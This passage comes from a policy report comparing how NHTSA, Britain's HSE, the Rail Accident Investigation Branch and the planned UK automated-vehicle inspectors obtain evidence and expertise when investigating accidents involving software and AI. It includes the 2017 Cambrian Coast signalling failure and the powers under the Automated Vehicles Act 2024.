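Technical knowledge would have been more useful for checking Wood's answer about the sensors. Exponent later found that the software had briefly detected the woman's legs under the car but had never classified or tracked her. An engineer could have tested his answer against the car's logs. The video could not show what the software had detected, the mistaken side impact or the mislabelled map.

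A duty to hand over complete data would therefore have exposed the omission more reliably than extra specialists. Cruise already had a duty to describe what happened after the crash, and it twice failed to do so. A written description lets the company decide which facts matter, and Cruise left much of that decision to a paralegal. Companies would have less opportunity to leave something out if NHTSA required them to attach the full recording to the one-day report. In this case NHTSA would probably have received the video without asking again, because one of Cruise's lawyers wrote after the meeting that the company would send it.

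The GM case shows that having data is not enough. NHTSA had the trooper's report for more than six years before the recall, but the people who read it did not understand its importance. The agency needs staff to examine what companies send, and those who examine sensor logs need to know how the driving software works.

### The Office of Automation Safety and the 2025 dismissals

NHTSA created the Office of Automation Safety in 2023. Its engineers write rules and guidance for automated vehicles, consider requests for exemptions from safety standards, and run research. The Advanced and Emerging Technologies Division, in a different part of the agency, investigates possible defects.

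In February 2025 NHTSA cut 4% of its workforce as part of a government-wide removal of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires, according to CBT News' *NHTSA cuts 4% of workforce amid ongoing Tesla investigations*. The Verge's *NHTSA staffers evaluating the risks of self-driving cars were reportedly fired* reported that about 30 people lost their jobs and that many of them had worked on the risks of self-driving cars. The Office of Automation Safety reportedly lost three of about seven people. That would be nearly half of the office but only a tenth of those dismissed, so "many" may be an exaggeration.

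One of the dismissed workers said the cuts could weaken NHTSA's understanding of self-driving technology. The agency replied that it was still larger than before its recent expansion. That doesn't address the worker's concern, because an agency can grow while losing the few people who understand a particular technology. Dismissing probationary staff is especially damaging to a new office, because many of its specialists are likely to be recent hires.

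The dismissals also raised a question about conflicts of interest. The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body behind them, was closely associated with Elon Musk, whose company Tesla was under investigation by NHTSA. The rule used for the dismissals applied to probationary employees across the government, so it is not evidence that anyone chose these specialists because of their work. But Tesla could still benefit from a weaker regulator.

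NHTSA's staff continued to shrink. Foley & Lardner, a law firm that advises carmakers, later cited a reported cut of about 25% since January 2025, through buyouts, dismissals and retirements. If that figure is right, NHTSA is still larger than before its expansion only if the expansion had increased its staff by more than a third. The firm also counted more than 30 investigations that NHTSA had opened or upgraded over the same period, so the cuts had not stopped enforcement. The 2023 audit suggests that NHTSA may have more trouble finishing those investigations than opening them.

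### Hiring in 2026

NHTSA was hiring again in 2026, advertising for engineers to fill several roles across the automation office's three divisions. Its vacancy notices do not show how many people remained in the office. The agency used direct hiring, which allows it to skip the usual ranking of applicants. It asked for knowledge of at least one relevant field, such as vehicle automation, robotics, software development or hazard analysis, but did not mention machine learning in the notice.

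Applicants must also meet the government's requirements for engineers. A computer science graduate can qualify, but generally needs further engineering credentials, such as a year of professional experience under an engineer's supervision. This could exclude some of the people who know most about how to train driving software.

The Advanced and Emerging Technologies Division was looking for an expert in human factors, the study of how people use machines. Such an expert would help in cases like the BlueCruise crashes, where investigators had to work out where drivers were looking. But only people already at NHTSA and some Federal Aviation Administration employees could apply, so the division could not use the post to recruit from a carmaker or a robotaxi company.

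Engineers in the automation office can reach grade 14 on the federal pay scale. NHTSA's *Crash Investigation Specialist* (2026), a job notice for a different grade 14 post in Washington, listed a salary of $143,913 to $187,093 a year. NHTSA's *Supervisory General Engineer* (2026), a notice for an engineer to run the agency's crash-avoidance testing division in Ohio, listed up to $197,200. Experienced engineers at self-driving companies can probably earn more. In 2020, GAO recommended that the department find out whether its recruiting methods, including special payments, were working. That recommendation was one of the four still open in January 2026.

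Recruiting from industry would bring in people who know how companies build and test these systems, but some of them may own shares in firms they would regulate. New engineers in the automation office must disclose their finances within 30 days of appointment and every year afterwards. These disclosures help the agency identify shareholdings, but they are less useful for detecting whether an engineer is going easy on a company in the hope of working there later.

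The new engineers may also spend much of their time on exemptions from existing standards, which are among the office's duties, rather than on the evidence that investigators need. Covington (2026), another law firm, says the agency is trying to reduce regulation and prepare for large-scale deployment of automated vehicles.

Poor job security may also deter recruits. New staff may have to serve a probationary year, after which their employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. An engineer considering a move from industry would face that risk only a year or so after NHTSA dismissed staff who were on probation.

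## Britain's Health and Safety Executive: treating AI as one more workplace hazard

While NHTSA was hiring and losing software specialists, Britain's HSE mostly left AI to the inspectors and engineers it already had. HSE wants employers to manage AI like any other risk, once it "is no longer novel". Its published plans do not include a separate team to investigate AI accidents. British law makes this approach workable, because HSE can usually act against an employer for failing to control a danger without first explaining why a machine behaved as it did. The approach is less useful for finding out whether the same machine will hurt someone elsewhere.

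### Who investigates

Employers must report deaths, certain injuries and some near misses under the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations (RIDDOR). HSE assesses every report but investigates only some, based on the risk to people and the potential for regulatory impact. It also receives more than 40,000 reports of unsafe conditions a year from workers, the public and others. Local councils generally enforce the law in warehouses, shops and offices, so if an automated forklift injured someone in a retailer's warehouse, the first inspector would probably come from the council.

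For its own cases, HSE advises the general inspector in charge to involve specialists early and give them instructions, preferably in writing. Specialists must be as competent in the law as general inspectors, and HSE sometimes puts a specialist in charge of the whole investigation. After a death, the police may lead instead.

The HSE specialists whose work is closest to software deal with electrical, control and instrumentation systems, which monitor and adjust a plant's operation. HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)* links failures in process control and electrical equipment to many major accidents, including the one at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005. According to an HSE job notice reposted by Jobijoba, these specialists forensically analyse control systems after accidents in major-hazard industries, lead the technical side where necessary, and call in other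 experts. Another notice on Jobijoba offers recruits training in cyber security. This experience should help in investigating an AI accident, but less if the cause lies in a learned model.

HSE also has its own laboratory. According to HSE, a general inspector who wants help from the laboratory or an outside consultant must normally go through a specialist, except for routine samples, cases covered by an agreed procedure, and urgent requests when no specialist is available. Having a specialist frame the question makes sense, since a general inspector might ask the wrong one, but a shortage of specialists could then delay access to outside experts too.

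### Section 20 and software on someone else's computer

Inspectors get most of their evidence powers from section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. They can have a suspect machine tested, and can keep it for as long as they need to examine it, prevent tampering or preserve it for court. Before testing it, they must consult suitable people about the dangers, and they must normally let someone responsible for the premises attend the test if that person asks. They can also take samples, and bring in equipment and anyone else HSE has authorised, such as a robotics engineer.

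These powers work well for a robot whose controller is in the factory. But inspectors can test and seize only an "article or substance" found on premises they can enter, and a model running on a supplier's server may not qualify. Section 20 does not mention software, source code or training data. An inspector would probably have to use its broader powers, which cover any necessary document and require people to give "facilities and assistance" with things under their control. A warehouse operator might then have to download its logs for the inspector. Getting the model itself from a supplier abroad would be harder.

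Since 2020 the section has also specified that inspectors cannot use it to obtain communications data from a telecoms operator without the operator's consent. This could matter if a remotely supervised vehicle hit someone and investigators needed to know whether the vehicle had lost its mobile connection.

Inspectors' power to compel answers may be more useful than their power to seize things. They can also require the person to sign a declaration that the answers are true. Prosecutors cannot use those answers against the person who gave them, or against that person's spouse or civil partner. An engineer could therefore admit to a design mistake without the admission being used against them, although section 20 does not protect the engineer's employer in this way.

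The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, is gaining a similar power to question people. William Malcolm of the ICO said, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), that new legislation would let it compel witnesses for the first time. The ICO would also be able to require technical reports, which section 20 does not expressly provide for. An HSE inspector could question a developer's staff but might not know enough to ask the right questions, and a full written analysis would be easier for an outside expert to check than the staff's answers.

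### Why an inspector can act without explaining the algorithm

Britain's goal-setting law lets employers choose how to control risks. But once HSE has shown in court that the work exposed someone to a risk, section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system on some refuse lorries that stops the bin lift from operating while a worker is in the danger zone. If the system missed someone and the lift injured them, an engineer might need weeks of tests to find out why. Under HSE's approach, the inspector can instead ask what was supposed to protect the worker if the system failed. If the employer had removed an older safeguard, never tested the system in heavy rain, or ignored drivers who reported earlier misses,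 it may have broken the law whatever went wrong inside the model.

The government takes a similar view of AI law in general. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) that companies have the same responsibilities under existing law whether they use AI or a simpler statistical method. He added that in most areas regulators check compliance after a product's release.

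The argument is weaker when the employer could not reasonably have known about the danger. If the supplier of the bin-lift system changed its model overnight and the new version was worse at detecting people in dark clothing, the employer might have a good defence. HSE is also the market surveillance authority for workplace machinery, so it could investigate the supplier, but it would need to understand what the update had changed. Other owners of the same lorries would also want to know this, and they would not learn it from a conviction for a missing safeguard at one depot.

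### HSE's preparations for AI

According to HSE, employers must assess the risks, including cyber security threats, of any use of AI that affects health and safety at work. HSE staff from across the organisation share knowledge and identify problems through an internal common interest group. HSE has reviewed machinery standards with robotics and AI in mind, contributes to international standards, and has studied AI in process safety with support from the government's AI Security Institute. It also ran a sandbox for construction safety technology. It says it is building AI expertise among its specialists and scientists, but it does not say how many people this involves or whether members of the interest group are available for investigations.

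In 2026/27 HSE plans to publish guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI. It will also study whether people in high-hazard industries think less carefully when AI helps them make safety decisions. It also plans to consult on RIDDOR and ask what people want from a digital reporting service. A question on the new form about whether an automated system was involved would help HSE count AI accidents, but HSE has not said whether it will propose one.

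HSE also uses AI in its work. At its annual meeting in July 2025, its chair, Sarah Newton, said language models were helping HSE compare the hazards that cause accidents with the ones its inspectors usually look for on site. HSE started with construction and later included major-hazard industries. According to the British Safety Council's *HSE defends use of AI for protecting workers at AGM*, a Unite union official complained at the same meeting about excessive AI monitoring of workers. Sarah Albon, HSE's chief executive, replied that cameras could protect people by immediately detecting missing safety equipment or someone leaving a safe area. She said employers should consult unions first.

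### A survey of AI at work

HSE's scientists collected examples of AI in the industries it regulates to learn what its inspectors might encounter. Chambers and colleagues asked HSE staff for cases they knew of and ran an anonymous survey, mainly through LinkedIn, from August to November 2024. After they removed 47 invalid entries, such as duplicates and wish lists, 247 uses in 14 sectors remained. They attribute 150 of these to the survey, which would leave 97 from staff, but the paper is inconsistent about where the original entries came from.

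To sort the uses, the team had a language model convert each description and each category definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The team then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is higher when two meanings are closer, and put each use in the category with the highest score. If that score was below 0.3, the use went into "Other". In a sample of 100 descriptions, this method chose the right broad category 84% of the time, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

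| Category | Share of the 247 uses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% | Drafting risk assessments, analysing accident reports |
| Control of plant or equipment | 21.0% | Driverless quarry vehicles, warehouse forklifts, industrial processes |
| Occupational monitoring | 16.2% | Checking for protective equipment, detecting tired drivers |
| Maintenance | 3.6% | Predicting equipment failures |
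| Other | About 33% | Uses that matched no category closely enough |

Control of plant or equipment, the category most like the car cases, accounted for about 52 uses. Generating safety documents was more common, making up a quarter of all the examples in a finer classification. This is a problem for HSE because inspectors use the risk assessment as evidence of how carefully an employer thought about a danger. A risk assessment written by a language model could list sensible precautions that no manager had considered. Inspectors can still ask who checked it and whether workers followed it, which requires no knowledge of AI.

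For computer vision systems, 23.5% of the answers about the underlying technology were "Don't know". The researchers suspect that many firms buy complete camera systems without realising that they contain learned models. These firms are unlikely to ask their suppliers about updates or to keep the logs an investigator would need. Respondents warned that "black box" systems could complicate accident investigation.

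The researchers say their sample does not represent British industry. Participants volunteered, described their own systems, and varied widely in their knowledge of AI. The results also don't show how often these systems hurt anyone. The most practical result for inspectors is the searchable database, which HSE staff continue to update. An inspector who encounters an unfamiliar system can check whether anyone has reported a similar one and learn how it works.

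### What HSE's machinery cases turned on

HSE has prosecuted at least one company over a robot injury. On 6 May 2008 a manufacturing robot struck Michael Brewer, an employee of Dura Automotive Body and Glass Systems UK, of Castle Bromwich. The blow damaged his voice box and almost paralysed one side of his body. The company was fined £30,000 and had to pay £20,000 in costs, according to HRreview's *Firm fined after robot injures worker*.

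The published details do not show which of the robot's records, if any, HSE examined. A robot's controller may store its program, fault codes and the state of the switches on its safety gates. These records could show whether the robot was running automatically while someone was within its reach. Factory robots of that period generally repeated movements a person had programmed, so a control engineer could compare the records with the program. That comparison would reveal less about a robot that had learned its movements from examples.

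HSE's reasoning is easier to see in a more recent case, which involved a hydraulic arm instead of a robot. A worker at Bridgnorth Aluminium was kneeling in a casting mould when the arm, which carried molten metal around the foundry, fell on him. His colleagues needed three minutes to relieve the pressure by lowering the floor of the mould, and another 19 minutes to lift the arm, as HSE's *Aluminium manufacturer fined £300,000 after worker crushed* (2025) describes. The British Safety Council's *Metal manufacturer fined £300k after worker crushed by hot hydraulic arm* reports three findings:

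- the hydraulics failed;
- the safety bar meant to hold the arm up was not fit for purpose;
- the company had not assessed the risk of the arm falling.

Only the first finding concerns why the arm fell. The other two would have been just as damaging to the company if a software fault had released the arm.

In another case, the danger was plainly visible. A maintenance engineer at Factory Services UK, an animal-feed manufacturer on Merseyside, had his arm dragged into a conveyor and waved at a security camera for help. HSE's *Manufacturer fined after worker suffers life-changing injuries in conveyor incident* says the company had let workers reach dangerous parts of machinery for many years. The company was fined £160,000.

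Machine learning was not the deciding issue in any of these cases. Neither HSE's account of its approach to AI nor Chambers and colleagues' paper cites an HSE prosecution in which it was. It is therefore unclear how much a British court would expect an employer to know about the weaknesses of a machine-learning system.

### Money and staff since 2024

In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to prepare regulators for AI, according to UKTIN's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* records that the government later told Parliament it was still working out how to allocate the money. By January 2026, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) listed a £3.6 million AI Capability Fund and an £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund. The government's figures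 do not show whether either fund came out of the original £10 million.

Much of the money went to projects that had little to do with investigating accidents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of regulators, received £800,000 from the AI Capability Fund for an online library to help innovators understand the rules (DRCF, 2025). The Office for Nuclear Regulation received £261,028 for a sandbox project on computer vision and data classification, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026 (ONR, 2025). HSE collaborated on nuclear sandboxing. The Civil Aviation Authority's plan to use AI to analyse air accident reports, described in the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, was closer to accident work.

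The UK government's *New funding for regulators to cut red tape*, which announced another round of the Pioneer Fund, cites an independent evaluation by the National Centre for Social Research. The government does not appear to have published an evaluation of the AI Capability Fund, so there is little basis for judging whether the fund improved regulators' skills.

Staffing varies widely among British regulators. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom had about 100 technology experts and about 60 experts in AI and machine learning. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, with a small increase expected in the coming year. HSE does not give a comparable figure for AI specialists in its account of its approach to AI.

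The UK government says the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. The institute tests advanced models and does not regulate workplaces, but it already supports HSE's research and would be an obvious place to borrow experts for an investigation.

Ministers have so far put more emphasis on adoption than on investigation. In January 2026 they wrote to 19 regulators, including HSE, asking each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and report on it every year. *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026) suggested clearer guidance, approval processes that can handle frequent updates, access to data, and sandboxes. The ministers did not ask regulators to train investigators or work out what evidence they would need after an accident.

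### Whether general inspectors can absorb the work

Critics doubt that regulators already short of money can take on AI. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that a parliamentary committee objected that the £10 million came after austerity had left regulators short of resources for their existing duties. *AI regulation in the UK*, by another law firm, Bird & Bird, says some regulators lack the resources and technical expertise to address AI meaningfully.

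HSE's guidance on allocating specialists' time suggests that some non-fatal accidents involving AI might have to wait for a specialist. It lists 11 types of work for managers to consider, apparently in order of priority. Major incidents come first and fatal accidents second. Serious accidents that cause significant public concern, or could happen again if nobody investigates, come third. Other serious accidents for which there are no published standards come seventh, below planned inspections and the training of new specialists. Standards for AI in machinery are still under development, so a non-fatal injury involving AI could easily fall into the seventh group. However, the list dates from 2020 and managers set their own criteria, so a specialist might still take such a case quickly.

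The best reply is that most workplace accidents can be investigated without an AI specialist. Bridgnorth Aluminium and Factory Services failed to control dangers that a general inspector could understand, and much of the evidence against Uber after the Tempe crash also concerned supervision and risk assessment. If AI accidents follow the same pattern, HSE would benefit more from extra general inspectors than from a small team of machine-learning engineers.

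That pattern may be partly misleading, though, because HSE publicises cases in which it has won a conviction. If nobody could explain an accident and the employer had taken sensible precautions, the case might never reach court. The published cases therefore cannot show how many investigations ended because HSE did not understand the software.

General inspectors could close part of this gap with modest training. On the first visit, they should ask which software version was running, where its logs are, and whether the supplier has changed anything since the accident, and they should get the logs copied before the system overwrites them. They don't need to interpret a model to do this. Council officers need the same training, because they generally cover the warehouses where automated forklifts are already in use. Training inspectors and council officers is ninth on HSE's list of demands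 on its specialists' time.

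## British transport investigators: a rail software failure and the new inspectors for automated vehicles

Britain's transport investigators must establish what caused an accident, because that is their main job and they cannot punish anyone. HSE, by contrast, can prosecute an employer without finding out exactly why a machine went wrong. Separate branches within the Department for Transport investigate air, marine and rail accidents. In 2017 the rail branch had to explain a software failure in Wales after staff had deleted the best evidence, and it relied on the supplier to work out what had happened. Parliament has since created inspectors for automated vehicles with strong powers to obtain evidence, but the government does not expect to finish the rules for these vehicles until late 2027.

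### Trains without speed limits

The Cambrian Coast line runs from Dovey Junction to Pwllheli and has no trackside signals. Since 2011 a computer in the control centre at Machynlleth has radioed each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. The driver sees the limit on a screen, and equipment on the train enforces it. In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed limits, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming.

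The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) traces the failure to just after 11 p.m. on 19 October. A train at Machynlleth tried to reclaim a stretch of its route that it had already released and that the system had given to another train. The control computer restarted, as it was designed to do in such conflicts. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year.

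The restart erased the temporary speed limits, which the computer kept in volatile memory. A second computer, the GEST server, held a copy and should have sent it automatically, but did not. The next morning three trains ran along the line without the limits, and none of the drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth train went through a 30 km/h limit near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported that his display was wrong.

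### What the signallers saw

After a restart, signallers had to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list before clicking a button to let trains run again. That night the screen showed every limit with a green flag, which meant the control computer had received it. The button was also active, although the software should have disabled it if the limits did not match.

The GEST server's program was divided into threads, parts that run alongside one another. One thread communicated with the control computer and another with the signallers' screen. The "Operation thread", which passed information between them, had stopped. No alarm sounded because nothing monitored that thread, and the other two still sent messages every half-second to confirm that their own connections worked. The screen received new information about the limits only when something changed, so it kept showing the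 flags from before the restart.

The flags gave one sign of the fault, which was that they all came back together. Normally they turned red, disappeared and came back one at a time. Signallers did not have to watch the flags return. Laboratory tests later showed that the fault would also have produced an "unknown exception" message, but on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. Neither the signallers' training nor the user manual mentioned it.

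European rules required the system to manage speed limits to safety integrity level 4, the strictest of four levels, or about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The GEST server was built only to level 2, and its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. That check was useful only if the screen got its information independently of the upload, but the screen and the upload both depended on the Operation thread.

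### The records staff deleted

Staff lost important evidence while trying to restore normal service. A signalling technician restarted the computers several times and, shortly before noon, called a support engineer at Ansaldo STS. On the engineer's advice, the technician deleted the database of speed limits, and staff re-entered the limits by hand. Normal service resumed at 15:50.

| Record | What happened to it | What it showed or could have shown |
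|---|---|---|
| Maintenance system's log | Saved | The server had sent all the limits correctly after the previous restart, on 27 September |
| Maintenance staff's journal | Survived | No entry for anyone opening the database between the two restarts |
| GEST server's event log | Overwritten | Whether the Operation thread had stopped |
| GEST server's database | Deleted | Whether the data were corrupt |

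The technician and the engineer had not saved the last two because such data had never been useful to them. Neither Ansaldo STS nor Network Rail, which owns the line, had told staff what to keep.

Their improvised tests did leave some evidence that the database was corrupt. When they copied the first server's data to the second and restarted it, the technician saw the "unknown exception" message. After they cleared the first server's database, that server restarted successfully.

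### Rebuilding the failure in France

Hitachi STS, which by then included Ansaldo STS, carried out the software analysis. It could find little of the original design work, so its engineers had to reverse-engineer their own company's program. They also built a replica of the Machynlleth system in a laboratory in France.

The engineers used diagnostic software to stop the Operation thread and left the others running. The replica then failed in the same way as the real system. No other fault they tried matched the evidence from Machynlleth.

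They next looked for something that could have stopped the thread. The database stored each speed limit twice, once by its position in kilometres and once by its distance from a beacon on the track, with the same identity code on both copies. If one code was corrupt, the thread stopped when it read the database because it could not match the copies.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch calls this explanation "probable", a term it uses for causes that are highly likely but slightly uncertain. It could not determine whether a person, a software error or a faulty disk had corrupted the database, and it could not rule out a different trigger, such as a power fault or electromagnetic interference. It also could not establish why the supplier had missed the danger of relying on a single thread in its hazard analysis.

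The branch depended on Hitachi STS much as the NTSB depends on manufacturers under its party system. Hitachi's engineers proposed the first tests and reported their own conclusions, and the branch then asked for more. The branch's list of evidence includes no testing outside Hitachi's laboratory. The explanation is still convincing, because it matches what the technician saw on the day and reveals a serious weakness in Hitachi's own product.

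The method would be harder to use on a machine-learned driving system, which may have no equivalent of a single thread that engineers can stop.

### How the design passed its checks

The investigators learned a great deal from design documents. Ansaldo STS engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain wrote the program. The requirements stated that the screen must always show the limits the control computer held, but not that this information must take a separate route from the upload. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch thinks the Spanish team probably did not know a separate route was necessary. The test meant to validate the screen did not cover this kind of failure.

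The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to exposing the problem. The Welsh version of GEST was based on one for a French high-speed line, and the assessor raised a comment, in its most serious category, that it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo STS responded with a review by SNCF, the French state railway, and the assessor closed the comment.

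SNCF had reviewed a design that was still changing. Before the French line opened, Ansaldo STS changed its control computer so that it kept temporary speed limits after a restart. The same change in Wales would have prevented the incident, but Ansaldo STS had considered it unnecessary there because it trusted the signallers' check.

Network Rail also reviewed the documents. It had hired contractors with experience of similar projects, but nobody had asked them or the assessor to examine the detailed GEST requirements critically. An investigator can find gaps like these without reading code, but needs to know what a software safety case should contain.

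### What the branch recommended

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch made five recommendations:

- Network Rail should adopt a mandatory procedure for buying and modifying safety-critical software, covering products reused from other projects and the data that investigators would need.
- Hitachi STS should review how it identifies and tests safety requirements, including whether its programs can cope with corrupt data.
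- Network Rail should improve how it investigates software failures and shares the lessons between engineering disciplines.
- Network Rail and Hitachi STS should make sure that staff on the Cambrian lines save useful data after a failure, if necessary by installing equipment or downloading data regularly.
- Hitachi STS should provide a technical fix so that the correct speed limits are in place after every restart.

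The branch cannot enforce its recommendations, but the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), follows them up. ORR (2020) recorded Hitachi's review of its processes as implemented, and ORR (2021) did the same for the data procedure. In March 2023 the regulator closed the recommendation on buying software, according to Stewart (2023). Stewart (2024) reports that it closed the last two, including the technical fix, a year later, more than six years after the incident. Staff had introduced extra checks soon after the incident, including a daily check that the limits were reaching trains.

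### Inspectors for automated vehicles

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to appoint at least one inspector of automated vehicle incidents. Inspectors must be civil servants. Their main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles on British roads, not to establish blame or liability. They can investigate near misses as well as crashes.

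The new inspectors' remit covers only vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. It would exclude crashes of cars with partial driving automation, like those involving Ford's BlueCruise, and crashes of unauthorised test cars, like Uber's in Tempe.

Within that remit, the inspectors' powers suit software better than HSE inspectors' powers, which work best on equipment at the scene. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an inspector can require any person to provide information or material in whatever way the inspector considers appropriate. This appears broad enough to cover source code, a trained model or logs on a remote server. An inspector can also order people not to move or alter something. Such an order might have saved the records at Machynlleth if anyone had known to give it in time.

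With a warrant, inspectors can search premises, operate computers to access information, and demand explanations of what they find. They can enter without a warrant if the matter is urgent and waiting would undermine the investigation. They may seize something only if copying or recording it would not be enough. They can bring experts, who may use the same powers under supervision. Anyone who obstructs an inspector or knowingly gives false information can go to prison for up to two years.

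Inspectors can also demand evidence that the police hold, and can interview a witness before the police do, even if that person is a suspect. Ministers can make regulations to limit these powers.

### The companies' duties and the regulator's role

The Act makes an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for how each vehicle drives. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that ministers can require both kinds of company to collect and share safety data. The department expects each company to name a senior person responsible for giving the government full and accurate information.

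A company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading safety information or fails to provide required information. The offence is more serious if the information would have revealed a higher risk of a type of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone. The named person and senior managers can also face prosecution. These rules address the kind of omission Cruise made when it left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA.

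A separate regulatory scheme, probably run largely by two existing vehicle agencies, will check that companies meet their obligations. It will be able to fine a company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend a vehicle's authorisation. The Law Commissions, which advise government on law reform, recommended flexible civil penalties because criminal cases can be slow, expensive and uncertain.

The Department for Transport plans a "data-sharing firewall" that will prevent the regulator from obtaining evidence from the inspectors. The two will normally collect evidence separately, although inspectors may use data the regulator already holds, to spare companies duplicate requests. The government could have left crash investigation to the regulator or the police, who will need much of the same data, but the department says separate inspectors should look for lessons across the whole system without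 deciding who was at fault. Engineers may also speak more frankly to someone who cannot penalise their employer.

That advantage depends on what happens to their answers afterwards. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence for inspectors to disclose information or use it for another purpose without authority. An inspector's report may include facts from which readers could infer blame, but not an opinion on blame. The Act leaves it to regulations to decide whether courts can use the report, the information behind it or the physical evidence.

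The Act's chapter on inspectors does not expressly bar the use of their reports in damages suits, as American law does for NTSB reports. It also does not expressly protect people who are compelled to answer questions, as the law does when HSE compels them. Until ministers settle this, a company's lawyers have good reason to tell engineers to say as little as possible.

### Progress by late 2026

The inspectors' powers did not take effect when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law, and the government's legislation website marks the section on their purpose as "prospective". *Regulating the future* (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026) describes the department's December 2025 request for evidence on the wider rules. The department asked what specialist skills inspectors need, what to consider before appointing an outside expert, and how to obtain evidence held abroad. The last question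 is important because strong powers in Britain may not reach a developer's servers in another country.

In the chapter on incident investigation, the department asks respondents what costs the government should consider, but gives no number of inspectors, recruitment date or budget. It says inspectors who lack particular expertise could appoint someone who has it, but under the Act ministers must make regulations before an inspector can give outsiders investigative powers of their own.

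A consultation on ten draft safety principles for automated vehicles ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (Bourne, 2026). The principles will guide decisions on which vehicles to authorise, not how to investigate crashes. PACTS, a parliamentary advisory body on transport safety, also lists a consultation on the main regulations as a planned step. The full framework is expected in late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

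### The Road Safety Investigation Branch

The government has also promised, cancelled and revived a branch to investigate road safety more widely. Gooding and Box (2022), in *Road Collision Investigation Project (RCIP)*, recall the usual arguments that there are too many crashes for a single branch to investigate and that the police already look into the serious ones. Their project tested the case for a branch with £480,000 from the Department for Transport. According to the department's *Deepening our understanding of road traffic collisions*, the project concluded with an "unequivocal 'YES'".

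i-law's *UK's first ever Road Safety Investigation Branch to be set up* reported the original plan to recruit specialist inspectors, whose work would also help the country introduce self-driving vehicles. Opperman's *Letter from Minister for Roads and Local Transport* (2024) confirmed that the government had dropped the wider branch but still planned to investigate automated vehicle incidents.

In January 2026 the Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* revived the branch in a different form. It would be "data-led", studying patterns across many collisions. The department had already hired TRL, a transport research company, to develop options. Find Tender's *Road Safety Analytics Unit Discovery* (2025) puts the contract at £165,000 before tax.

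Greenwood (2026), in *Road Safety Investigation Branch*, told Parliament on 8 June that TRL's report was due by the end of the month and that the branch's operating model was still undecided. She said the branch would use large datasets, including data from connected vehicles, to identify risks, but she did not mention the automated vehicle inspectors. According to the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Steve Gooding, co-author of the 2022 report, had said five days earlier that it was unclear what the branch would be, what resources it would have and what data it could access.

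The two bodies could help each other. The branch might notice that one model of car brakes late unusually often, and the inspectors could then examine its software. But a branch that only analyses data would be a poor substitute for investigators who can secure a vehicle and its logs. The Cambrian failure, for example, hurt nobody, so it would hardly have shown up in accident statistics.

### One software team for every branch

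The department intends to model the new inspectors on the air, marine and rail branches. The best argument for keeping separate investigators for each mode of transport is that software is only part of each case. In Wales, rail investigators had to understand what signallers check after a restart, why level crossings need temporary speed limits, and how railways approve new equipment. A software engineer without that background might have found the stopped thread but missed the weakness in the signallers' check. The air and marine branches also follow their own international rules.

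Much of the technical work is similar in any vehicle. Investigators need to preserve logs, identify the software version, build a test system and judge whether a supplier's experiment supports its conclusion. A single branch may not have enough software cases to keep a specialist in practice. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch made a related point about engineers. It said those who develop signalling software could learn from the systems that control electrical switchgear, but it found no formal process in the rail industry for passing such lessons between disciplines.

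Even with a shared team, the rail branch would still have depended on Hitachi STS, which had the program and the means to build the replica. But the team's engineers could have designed the first tests and watched Hitachi run them. They could also have advised transport companies before the incident on what to save after a failure. That would have been more useful than an expert's visit afterwards, because the Cambrian data had gone within hours.

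The main risk is that several branches might need the same few people at once, as can happen with HSE's specialist inspectors. Investigators in each branch would therefore still need to know enough to secure the evidence and question a supplier. They should also stay in charge of their own cases, so that the investigation does not neglect training, procedures or management in favour of the software.

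The new inspectorate would be a sensible place for the shared team. Most of its cases are likely to involve driving software, which would keep the engineers in practice, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* already allows its inspectors to support the air, marine, rail and spaceflight investigators. Ministers could set this up without a new Act, but they would have to hire more than the one inspector the law requires.

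## European product-safety authorities: legal rights to logs, data and source code

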